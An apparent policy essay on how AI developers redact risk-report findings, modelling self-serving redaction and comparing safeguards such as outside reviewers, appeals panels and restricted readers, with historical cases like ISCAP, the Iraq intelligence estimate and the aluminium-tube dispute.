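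Readers can also look for published bad news, since the self-serving developer in the model never publishes any. If half of all findings are unfavourable, an honest developer's first ten published findings would all be favourable about 0.1% of the time. If only one in ten is unfavourable, this would happen 35% of the time, so a clean record is suspicious only where bad results are common. Outside the model, a self-serving developer could publish a few minor failures to look candid.

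Readers can probably best judge a redaction by what it leaves in place. In the model, a developer either publishes a finding or hides it completely, but most real findings have a verdict and details. The hazard is usually in the details, as in the DNA screening test on Claude Opus 5. If developers published the verdict of every finding and redacted only details, readers would no longer have to guess which redactions hide bad news. Removing the verdict too therefore needs a separate justification. Sometimes there is one, such as when the verdict would reveal that a company's monitors can't detect a particular kind of attack.

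### Readers may trust secrets too much

Psychologists have found that secrecy may make people trust information more, whereas the economists' models rely on readers becoming suspicious when information is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments on judgments about US foreign policy. In one, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

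In another experiment in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, participants rated information in documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council as better when it was secret than when it was public. Two of the researchers describe an experiment of this kind in a New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* The experiment used two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. According to the article, people also tend to think a national security decision is wiser if it is based on information labelled secret, even when the information is the same.

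The tendency has some basis. Sources and Methods (2013), a blog on intelligence analysis, notes in its summary of the research that secret information is sometimes better, particularly in strategic contexts. But in these experiments the label did not indicate better content, so people who relied on it made a mistake.

*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments, on nationally representative samples, about officials who anonymously reveal parts of a secret policy. It argues that these disclosures can raise support for using military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

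These findings may not carry over to AI companies. Participants judged a government's secrets, and in the experiments with policy papers they could read the text, whereas readers of a redacted document can't see what was removed. Many people would also probably trust a company less than they trust the National Security Council. The closest parallel is a developer's statement that its verdict rests partly on evidence too hazardous to publish. Readers should be less sure of such a verdict because they can't check some of the evidence, but the experiments suggest that some will be more sure.

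If readers are less suspicious than the models assume, developers gain more from self-serving redaction than the models predict. At h = 0.2, suspicious readers think there is an 83% chance that a self-serving developer's redaction hides bad news, so the developer gains little by hiding an unfavourable finding. If readers stay at 50%, the developer gains three times as much. Public suspicion is therefore a poor substitute for having someone read the redacted text.

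### Five safeguards compared

Lawmakers and developers have five main ways to discourage self-serving redactions.

| Safeguard | Who reads the hidden text | What the public gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated reason for each cut | Nobody outside the company | A claim to compare with the surrounding text | The reason may be false |
| Keeping the full text | Perhaps a court or investigator, later | Possibly a correction, years afterwards | It deters only if discovery is likely and costly |
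| A certificate from an outside reader | The outside reader | An opinion on the cuts or the summary | The company may drop a reader who refuses |
| A right to publish disagreement | The same reader | A warning that a particular cut matters | The text stays hidden |
| Appeal to a body that can order release | The appeals body | The text, or more of it | Delay, and someone must appeal |

We can compare the safeguards' effects using r, the share of harmless but unfavourable findings that a developer still hides once a safeguard is in place. With h = 0.2, the chance that a redaction hides bad news is 83% if r is 1, 75% if r is a half, 67% if r is a quarter and 58% if r is a tenth. A safeguard therefore has to stop nearly all improper redactions before readers can treat a redaction as neutral. Nobody has measured r for any of the five safeguards, but we can see what would raise or lower it.

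### Reasons and retained copies

Giving a reason for a redaction has no effect on r if nobody checks the reason. The self-serving developer can write "public safety" beside all 60 of its redactions, including the 40 that have no safety reason. California's SB 53 requires developers to justify redactions, but doesn't assign anyone to compare the justification with the redacted text.

Having to give reasons makes some lies harder. "Public safety" would look odd as the reason for withholding an answer in a staff survey, and a developer that gives a specific false reason leaves evidence that a court or a former employee could use later. More specific reasons help more in both ways. But officials often fail to be specific even when rules require it. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US classification system, examined nine of the guides that agencies use to decide what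 to classify. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) found some deficiency in eight of them. Three failed to give specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide. The sample was small and came from three organisations, but the guides were official documents written for trained staff.

If a company keeps the full text, someone can later check its reasons for redacting it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) assumes that managers can make verifiable statements about what they know, and notes that they learn much of it by reading and drafting budgets. AI developers similarly learn about risks from test logs and internal reports, which an investigator could read if the company still had them.

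Whether this deters anyone depends on the chance of discovery and the penalty. If hiding a bad result is worth $5 million to a developer and there is a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $50 million to make hiding it unprofitable on average. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too low, although damage to the developer's reputation might make up some of the difference. A duty to keep the removed text also doesn't help with results that the developer never wrote down.

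### A reader of both versions

An outside reader should see every redaction, because a developer with one terrible result needs only one improper redaction to hide it, and a small sample would probably miss that redaction. A reader who sees everything can, in principle, reduce r to zero by refusing to certify any report that contains an improper redaction.

The certificate should also cover, as separate questions, whether every cut was necessary and whether the public text gives a false impression. Necessary cuts can still leave a false impression if the dangerous findings were also the worst ones. In the example where 30% of unfavourable findings and 10% of favourable ones are hazardous, about 56% of an honest developer's published findings would be favourable, compared with 50% of all its findings. The reader can correct this by stating how many of the withheld findings were unfavourable,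 without describing any of them.

A certificate is worth little if the developer can look for a lenient reader in private. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of approving a misleading summary, a developer that can try them one after another and publish only an approval has a 66% chance of getting one. Milgrom's condition applies here too. A missing certificate is a bad sign only if the review isn't secret and the public knows in advance who the reviewer is.

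Amodei's proposed limits on redaction depend on a right to publish disagreement. This right goes further because the public doesn't have to guess what an absence means. Readers learn that a particular redaction hides bad news, while the details stay secret. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are partial examples. Developers would also have a reason to settle disputes before publication, which could lower r without any public disagreement.

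If a reviewer objects to a redaction and the developer insists that the passage is dangerous, the public still can't tell who is right. A reviewer who knows the tests well may know less about how attackers work, and a wrong decision to publish can't be undone. Someone with the relevant expertise and the authority to order release has to settle such disputes.

### The classification appeals panel

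The United States has had a body of this kind for government secrets since 1995, when a presidential order created the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members represent the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA may also send a voting member when the panel discusses CIA information.

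Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the panel. ISOO (2026) explains in its guidance that a requester can also go straight to the panel if the agency takes more than a year to make its first decision or more than 180 days to decide an appeal. The panel's decisions bind the whole government. Only the president can hear a further appeal, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

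The panel decides by majority, so an agency can't protect its secrets with its own vote alone. In an early case, in 1998, the panel ordered the full release of a September 1964 memo to President Johnson about the emergency authorisation of nuclear weapons. Defence agencies had refused to release its substance. *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success?* (2017), an article on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, reports that the panel reviewed over 2,400 documents up to the 2015 financial year and released more information from over 1,800 of them, about three quarters, including 694 in full.

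The rate varies a lot from year to year. The table combines figures from two National Archives press releases, *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003) and *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY2004 Annual Report*, with a presentation by ISCAP (2019) and the annual report for 2024. All except the 2002 figures are for financial years.

| Year | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
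|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 101 | 11% | 55% | 34% |
| 2004 | About 159 | 7% | 19% | 74% |
| 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

Whether one counts documents or pages also matters. In 2024 the panel released 61% of the documents in full, but these were mostly short and made up only 32% of the pages.

### What the reversals are evidence of

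The three-quarters figure does not measure how many classified documents contain improper secrets, because people choose which refusals to appeal, and experienced requesters choose those they expect to win. Unredacted advises requesters not to appeal cuts of a few sentences. Appeals also come from a small number of people. Of the 1,195 pending in 2024, a retired Air Force officer had filed 424 and a historian at the National Security Archive 269, together 58% of the backlog, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), an article on a legal research website.

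The reversal rate on appeal could overstate how many redactions are improper. Suppose 100 of 1,000 redactions are improper, and requesters appeal 80 of those but only 27 of the 900 proper ones. A panel that made no mistakes would reverse 80 of the 107 appealed decisions, or 75%, although only 10% of all redactions were improper.

Selection also works in the other direction, because agencies release much of the easier material before the panel sees a case. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2011) reports that 92% of initial requests between 1996 and 2010 led to the release of at least some of the information. The panel therefore mostly judges what agencies were least willing to release.

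Most of the documents are also decades old. A document may have needed to be secret in 1964 but not by 1998, so a reversal doesn't show that the agency was wrong to classify it originally.

The record is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that agencies are often poor judges of their own secrets. In more than 1,800 cases, officials with security clearances read the hidden text and decided that an agency was withholding more than it needed to. Most of these officials worked for agencies with secrets of their own, so they had little reason to favour disclosure for its own sake. AI developers, which also have sales to protect, are unlikely to be better judges of their own secrets.

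### Why an AI appeals body would have to be faster

The panel's worst failing is delay. It had 221 appeals waiting in 2010, 1,286 in 2019, and still more than 1,200 in August 2026. In the 2024 financial year it decided 14 and closed another 44 without a decision. At that pace, it would need about 21 years to clear the backlog, even with no new appeals. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*, a page listing recent decisions, shows that the panel released 38 documents in appeal 2008-026 on 31 August 2026. According to LLRX, appeals routinely take more than a decade, which in practice shuts out journalists. Developers may replace an AI model within months, so documents about it released even two years later would interest mainly historians.

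Agencies cause much of the delay. More than half of the waiting appeals reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline. Under ISOO's new guidance, the panel may send such cases back to the agency, which then has a second year to answer.

Agencies have also tended to ignore the panel's decisions. LLRX compares the panel to an appeal court whose rulings lower courts disregard, and says it publishes no real explanation for them. Requesters therefore have to contest the same kind of secret repeatedly. The August 2026 guidance requires agencies to update their classification guides after each decision, and ISOO says rulings will explain how the guides should change. It is too early to tell whether agencies will comply.

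Even a fast panel can do little about secrets that people don't know exist. In 2026 the panel upheld two refusals by the CIA to confirm or deny that it had the requested records. An unmarked omission from a risk report is even harder to challenge. People who have read the full text know what was withheld, and under US rules an official who lawfully holds classified information can challenge its classification. Someone at the NSA took such a challenge to the panel in the 2024 financial year. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified.

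An appeals body for AI could give the same right to a developer's staff and outside reviewers. It would need a deadline of weeks, and authority over private companies, which ISCAP lacks. Where full release would be dangerous, it could order a better summary, much as American judges do with classified evidence. It should also examine a random sample of redactions, in addition to those that people appeal. The sample would give the public an estimate of how many redactions are self-serving, which 30 years of ISCAP decisions can't provide.

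## Who is admitted to the restricted tier

An outside reader can expose a self-serving redaction only with access to the full text. The five main grounds for admitting someone are power to act on the finding, technical competence to check it, exposure to the harm, independence from the author, and ability to keep the secret. Few people qualify on all five, so a developer or government that relies on only one or two will exclude people it needs.

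### Five grounds that favour different people

Suppose tests show that a new model can help an attacker shut down water-treatment plants. An agency head can ask the developer to delay the release, but may not understand the tests. An academic who studies industrial equipment could find a mistake in the tests, but can't order anyone to act. A plant manager can disconnect the vulnerable machines and will have to deal with any attack. The developer's engineers understand the model best, but their employer wants to sell it. A retired intelligence officer might be the best at keeping the secret, but would have no use for the information.

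The table gives rough ratings of how well a typical member of each group meets the five grounds when the finding is about an American company's model.

| Candidate | Power to act | Technical competence | Exposure to the harm | Independence from the developer | Ability to keep the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive officials | High | Varies by agency | Medium | High | High |
| Legislators | High, but slow | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
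| Legislative staff | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High, if cleared |
| State regulators | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Independent scientists | Low | High | Low | High, unless the developer pays them | Medium |
| Infrastructure operators | High over their own systems | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival developers | High over their own models | High | Medium | Biased against it | Medium |
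| Allied governments | High at home | Varies by country | Medium | High | High |

Executive officials seem the safest people to admit, though someone must still decide which ones. The Commerce Department has a small unit of AI testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sen. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised them as a trusted resource for leading AI companies, shortly after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining the unit in. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA, which has much more experience than CAISI of keeping secrets, the job of deciding which models count as covered. Even the best government testers may know less than the companies. A Semafor columnist argues in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that the private sector knows far more about AI safety, and that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government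 a head start.

State regulators license hospitals and respond to disasters, so they may have to deal with the consequences of an attack, but California's emergency office gets only summaries that developers write. Rival developers could use a finding to fix the same fault in their own models, but they could also use it to win customers, so Kolt and colleagues propose sending them incident reports without technical secrets.

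Governments often use nationality as a proxy for trustworthiness. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) describes how the administration directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This rule excludes a vetted tester in the British government but not an unvetted American. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration had lifted the controls but was still blocking allies from the most powerful models.

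Britain's AI Security Institute then lost some of its early access. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US tests were complete, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which cites Politico. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The administration had reversed its request by 12 October, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The institute is technically competent and independent of the developers, but it could lose its access again if American policy changes.

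### How many senators read the Iraq estimate

People admitted to a restricted tier may not read the text. Every member of Congress could read the classified estimate on Iraq before the vote on war in October 2002. PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* explains that they had to read it in a secure room in the Capitol, and that many relied on oral briefings instead. It cites a 2004 *Washington Post* report that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary.

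A later survey, The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, found more readers. Journalists contacted all 69 sitting senators who had voted on the war, as well as former senators. Twenty-two said they had read the full estimate before voting. The offices of 38 said the senator had not read it or could not recall, and another 36 senators declined to comment or did not reply.

Neither count is exact. The *Post* got its figure from aides who guarded the document, and senators on the intelligence committee might have read a copy elsewhere without signing that log. The survey relied on memories almost five years old, and by then it was embarrassing to admit not having read the estimate. The true number is therefore probably between six and 22, which is less than a quarter of the Senate. It is unlikely to be much higher, because a senator who had read the estimate had good reason to say so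 in 2007.

Reading the full estimate could make a difference. Senator Bob Graham found what he called "vigorous dissents" in it, especially about the aluminium tubes, and voted against the war. But Graham chaired the intelligence committee and had asked for the estimate, so he may already have been more sceptical than his colleagues. Someone who relies on an oral briefing depends on the briefer to mention the dissents and can't check the footnotes.

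Four years later, a letter in the Congressional Record (2006) told senators that they could similarly read the classified version of an Intelligence Committee report on Iraq in the committee's offices, and urged them to do so. To read AI findings this way, legislators will need enough time before a vote and staff who can read the text for them.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Senator John Rockefeller became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. On 17 July that year, Vice President Dick Cheney briefed him on a secret programme under which the NSA intercepted international communications of people in the United States without court orders. His staff said this was the first he had heard of it (UPI, 2005).

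Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. Media Matters (2006) reprints part of the letter, in which he noted that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He could not discuss the briefing even with other senators on the committee, according to Talking Points Memo. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure rooms and published it in December 2005, after the press revealed the programme.

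The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said he was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed Rockefeller's claim to have had deep concerns, according to The Washington Times (2005). *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, in The American Spectator, accused Rockefeller of trying to score political points. Roberts reasonably argued that a senior senator is not powerless. Rockefeller could have raised his objections with Roberts, asked for another briefing or opposed the committee's budget for the agency. But none of these steps would have told him whether the programme was legal or how it worked, the questions he said he could not answer without help.

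Lawmakers outside the small group had even less information than Rockefeller, who had been told some of the facts but could not get advice on them. In March 2006 Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to let a special court rule on whether the programme was constitutional. In a statement on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, he complained that he could not get the administration to give its position on the bill, not even a "no". He also argued that the administration had to give his committee enough information to do its work.

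### Limited notification and what members may say

The US National Security Act normally requires the president to tell both congressional intelligence committees about covert actions, which are secret operations meant to influence events abroad. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

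Congress tightened this rule in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for the limit and reconsider it within 180 days. The other committee members must also be told that the eight have received something and be given a general description of it. Congress therefore has its own two tiers of disclosure, with a full version for eight people and a summary for the other committee members. Rockefeller's colleagues had no right to such a summary in 2003. Critics also doubted that the law allowed limited notification of the surveillance programme, because intercepting communications is normally intelligence collection, not covert action.

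A briefed member of Congress may express concern about a programme but may not reveal classified details in public. The main exception comes from the Constitution, which protects members from prosecution and lawsuits for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the Constitution protected him and his aide for what they did at the hearing, but not for his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers. A member who revealed classified details on television could therefore face prosecution.

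Either chamber can also punish a member whose speech in Congress breaks its secrecy rules, and officials may tell that member less in future. Since 1976, the Senate has had a lawful way to publish classified information. Its intelligence committee can vote to release it and, if the president objects within five days, the full Senate can decide. But Rockefeller would have had to persuade colleagues to vote on a programme he could not describe to them.

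The rule for eight congressional leaders would not normally apply to an AI risk finding, because such a finding isn't a covert action. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require agencies to tell Congress anything. Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, is one of the eight. In August 2026, he and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

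*Five questions the US government should answer*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of AI incidents. This would be an improvement, but leaders who can't show the notice to technical staff would have the same problem Rockefeller had.

### The unpublished criteria for trusted partners

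Trusted partners may not get a written finding about a model's dangers, but early access lets them learn what it can do. Anthropic chose companies and agencies that could fix weaknesses in their systems and browsers for the first such scheme, Project Glasswing, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had given roughly 50 organisations access to its Mythos model, and it announced an expansion to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order.

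The government now helps to choose the partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's statement that it began one release with a few trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. It also cites a report that the administration later gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, discusses a CNBC report that developers' partner lists now need official approval, although the White House calls participation voluntary.

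Companies badly want to be on these lists. But nobody outside the administration understands how to get on one, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. A company that officials turn down can't tell whether it lacked security or technical skill, or had offended someone. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that the arrangement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. It also reports that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision the company is fighting in court. Without published criteria, it would be hard to prove that officials had chosen partners for political reasons, though none of this shows that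 they have.

Mingyan Liu proposes a remedy in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish function-based criteria for partners, meaning criteria based on what an organisation does. For example, a criterion might admit any company that maintains software that hospitals or power stations depend on, if it can repair the software quickly and store the model securely. A small company that maintains a widely used program would then qualify, while a large bank that only wanted an early look at the model might not.

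Published criteria would reveal little to an attacker, who can already guess that power companies and software makers matter. The government could keep individual security checks confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked for the framework's release, also accepts that officials may withhold some portions. Criteria can't remove all discretion, because someone still has to judge what counts as "quickly" or "securely", but a rejected company could at least argue that it met the criteria.

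### Clearances for outside testers

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Gottheimer objected to relying on outside testers, saying they lack capacity and clearances. But the government decides who gets a clearance, so the lack of one is a weak reason to exclude outsiders permanently. Capacity is harder to fix and depends partly on access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

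Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess frontier models, which would answer much of Gottheimer's objection. These centres are outside organisations that do research for the government under long-term agreements, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and technical staff, and developers don't fund them. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Under the present order, the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check for errors.

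These centres would be more independent of AI developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already funds much of their work. A centre might be more willing to tell OpenAI that its safeguards were poor than to tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor. Letting one or two cleared academics with secure jobs elsewhere read the centre's assessment would reduce this problem.

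Rep. Josh Gottheimer's position is compatible with most of this, since he says only that outsiders can't replace a government review. He also supports admission based on exposure. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he argued that developers must share dangerous models with relevant infrastructure operators as well as the government.

### How large the group should be

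Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among n organisations is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each organisation independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% for 50 organisations and 18% for 200. A group that is safe at one size may therefore not be safe at four times that size. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and real leaks aren't fully independent, since one spy or careless contractor may serve several companies.

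More readers can also cause delay. The Brennan Center points out that government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a weakness is and how to repair it, and that repairs take time even when they agree. Thirty days is already short for settling these questions and making repairs. Adding an outside assessor would take longer still. The failed attempt to share the H5N1 papers suggests the delay would be especially long if officials began vetting people only after they received a dangerous result.

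A small group is more likely to miss its own mistakes, because it may lack the right expertise. It is also easier to capture, meaning its members come to serve the interests they should be checking. A company that depends on officials for early access has a reason not to criticise them. Those inside also gain a commercial advantage. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that developers who know how a review works can prepare for it, while the rest have to guess. In the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators warn that foreign companies and governments may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process can suddenly cut off access to American ones.

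Publishers can weigh these drawbacks separately for each part of the text. Suppose 200 organisations have a legitimate use for a finding, but only 20 need the part that would help an attacker. If the other 180 get everything else, the chance that the dangerous part leaks falls from 18% to 2%. A leak of the remaining material, such as success rates and caveats, would do much less harm.

### A finding that affects hospitals

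Suppose government testers have an unreleased model try 20 times to break into a common brand of drug infusion pump and, from there, into the rest of a hospital's network. It succeeds 14 times, using a flaw the pump's manufacturer doesn't know about. Such a finding is plausible, since Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The table shows one way to divide the finding.

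| Reader | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Pump manufacturer | The flaw and a working attack | The prompts that got past the model's safeguards |
| Model's developer | The prompts and a full record of the attempts | The names of exposed hospitals |
| CISA and federal health officials | Affected pumps, success rate, number of hospitals, date of the repair | The prompts |
| Hospitals' technical staff | Affected pumps, how to isolate them, signs of a break-in | The working attack |
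| State health officials | Which hospitals may lose equipment, and for how long | Technical details of the flaw |
| Rival developers | The type of attack, so that they can test their own models | The brand of pump |
| Allied cyber agencies | The same as CISA, if their hospitals use the pump | The prompts |
| Congressional committees and cleared staff | Success rate, uncertainty, what agencies did and when | The working attack |
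| Independent assessor | Everything | Nothing |

The hospitals are the most exposed, but they can't repair the pump. The manufacturer can, so it should hear first. Choosing trusted partners by exposure alone would admit a large hospital chain but might miss the manufacturer, which would qualify under a criterion based on function because hospitals depend on its equipment.

The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a secret in a given year, a secret shared with all of them would almost certainly get out within that year. The notice to hospitals should therefore contain only what officials would be willing to see in a newspaper. Attackers could learn where to look from the pump's name alone, so officials have a reason to delay the notice until the pump can be repaired. But if the repair will take months, or if someone is already using the flaw,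 hospitals need to isolate their pumps sooner.

A small rural hospital may have nobody who can act on the notice. CISA's duties under the order include helping state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity resources, according to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. A Senate spending proposal from November calls for a dedicated CISA adviser in every state, MeriTalk reports. Such an adviser could help the hospital disconnect its pumps without giving anyone there the full finding. The senators' letter mentions a frontier model whose refusals hindered specialists responding to a break-in, so these specialists may also need a less restricted model.

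Congressional committees need to know whether officials warned the hospitals in time and whether the model is safe to release. Fourteen successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 70%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A senator in Rockefeller's position could ask an engineer on the committee's staff whether this result justifies delaying the release, and neither would need to see the attack.

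## What is lost when outsiders cannot check the evidence

A small group of readers can easily miss a mistake in a risk finding. In the infusion pump example, the testers might have set up the hospital's network without its usual defences, which would make the 70% success rate misleadingly high. Publication helps catch such mistakes by bringing in more readers, some of whom start from different assumptions or can repeat the test. Many of them have no stake in the result, so they lose nothing by reporting a flaw.

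### The chance of finding a flaw

If each reader has an independent 5% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one of n readers spots it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This is 40% for 10 readers and 99.4% for 100.

Readers in a restricted tier are rarely independent, because they often have similar training and trust the same sources. If there is an even chance that all 10 share the assumption that hides the flaw, their chance of finding it falls by half, to 20%. Even 100 similar readers would find the flaw only about 50% of the time. But two groups of 50 would find it 71% of the time if each group had a separate even chance of sharing such an assumption.

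Skill can make up for small numbers. One specialist with a 40% chance of spotting the flaw is about as likely to find it as 10 readers who each have a 5% chance, which is a good argument for a small, expert tier. But even a specialist can't spot an unrecorded mistake, such as a wrongly labelled sample, just by reading the report. Someone who repeats the test might get a different result and investigate why.

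Finding a flaw also achieves nothing if the people in charge ignore it, as they did in a dispute over aluminium tubes before the Iraq war.

### How the Energy Department lost the argument about the tubes

In 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, the US government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. In an October 2002 intelligence estimate, most agencies treated the tubes as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

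The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, called this largely a technical question whose critical facts "were known or knowable". The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had used in 1996. They would also have made poor centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built from them to make one bomb a year, and before 1991 it had built a prototype that was four to five times as productive. The price was not unusual either. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 per tube for a less precise version, yet in the estimate, agencies took Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 as a sign of high priority.

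The CIA was more confident because the US Army's experts on conventional weapons said the tubes were poor choices for rockets. But the Army's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. The Energy Department had circulated the dimensions in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received its reports. The commission thought they should have found out anyway. Shortly before the estimate, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

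The agencies that disagreed with the Energy Department shared an assumption, as in the arithmetic above. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and were afraid of doing so again. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army's analysts called this a cover story, and so treated evidence against their theory as evidence of Iraqi deception.

The agencies' voting system made this worse. Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, explains that roughly ten agencies had one vote each, and that those without centrifuge expertise far outnumbered those with it. The Energy and State Departments dissented but were outvoted. A standing committee of nuclear scientists could have examined the question, but according to an official it never did.

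Brookings, a think tank, called the Energy Department "the only consistent bright spot in this mess". This is a fair description of its work on the tubes, but the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, based on other evidence that the commission found very thin. Its analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Its specialists were competent and had full access, but the department was part of a government preparing for war.

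### What outsiders could contest

The tubes became a public issue on 8 September 2002, when officials described them to the *New York Times*. The same day, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that they were "really only suited for nuclear weapons programs". David Albright, a physicist who had inspected Iraq's nuclear sites, knew that many centrifuge experts disagreed. He wrote a report arguing that the tubes were also suitable for rockets, and the *Washington Post* covered it on 19 September. The administration had to admit significant dissent.

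Outsiders could challenge Rice's claim because the dimensions of old centrifuges were public and some American rockets use the same alloy. They could not inspect the tubes, check the CIA's tests of how fast they could spin, or discover what the Army's analysts didn't know. They also couldn't rule out that the CIA was keeping better evidence secret. American readers had to learn from another government, in the British dossier of 24 September, that there was "no definitive intelligence" linking the tubes to a nuclear programme. Albright thinks this admission settled whether the CIA had better evidence.

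Government scientists could have told the public much more, but many were afraid to. One complained to Albright that officials could release anything they wanted but expected the scientists to keep quiet. In a press report that Global Policy Forum (2002) reposted, Albright said another had told him that his phone was being monitored. These claims are anonymous, and the commission found no evidence of political pressure on the agencies' assessments. The claims and the commission's finding could both be true, since officials can discourage scientists from speaking publicly without changing what analysts write in secret.

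Closed debate helped the few people who heard it. Peter Zimmerman, the scientific adviser to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, helped arrange two classified briefings in late September where both sides presented their case. Many people on the committee became convinced that the tubes were more likely meant for rockets, according to Albright, but most members of Congress heard little of the debate before they voted in October.

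The outsiders with the best evidence worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. In the 1990s its inspectors had seen thousands of identical tubes that Iraq had bought for rockets, and some of its experts had built aluminium centrifuges. When inspections resumed, they could check their view against Iraqi design records and interviews. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

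The IAEA was even quicker to detect forged documents that described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA had still not checked whether they were genuine when, in January 2003, President Bush referred to Iraqi efforts to buy African uranium. The intelligence agencies had missed the forgery for months, but the IAEA recognised it immediately from misspelled words, incorrect titles and flawed letterheads once the United States gave it copies.

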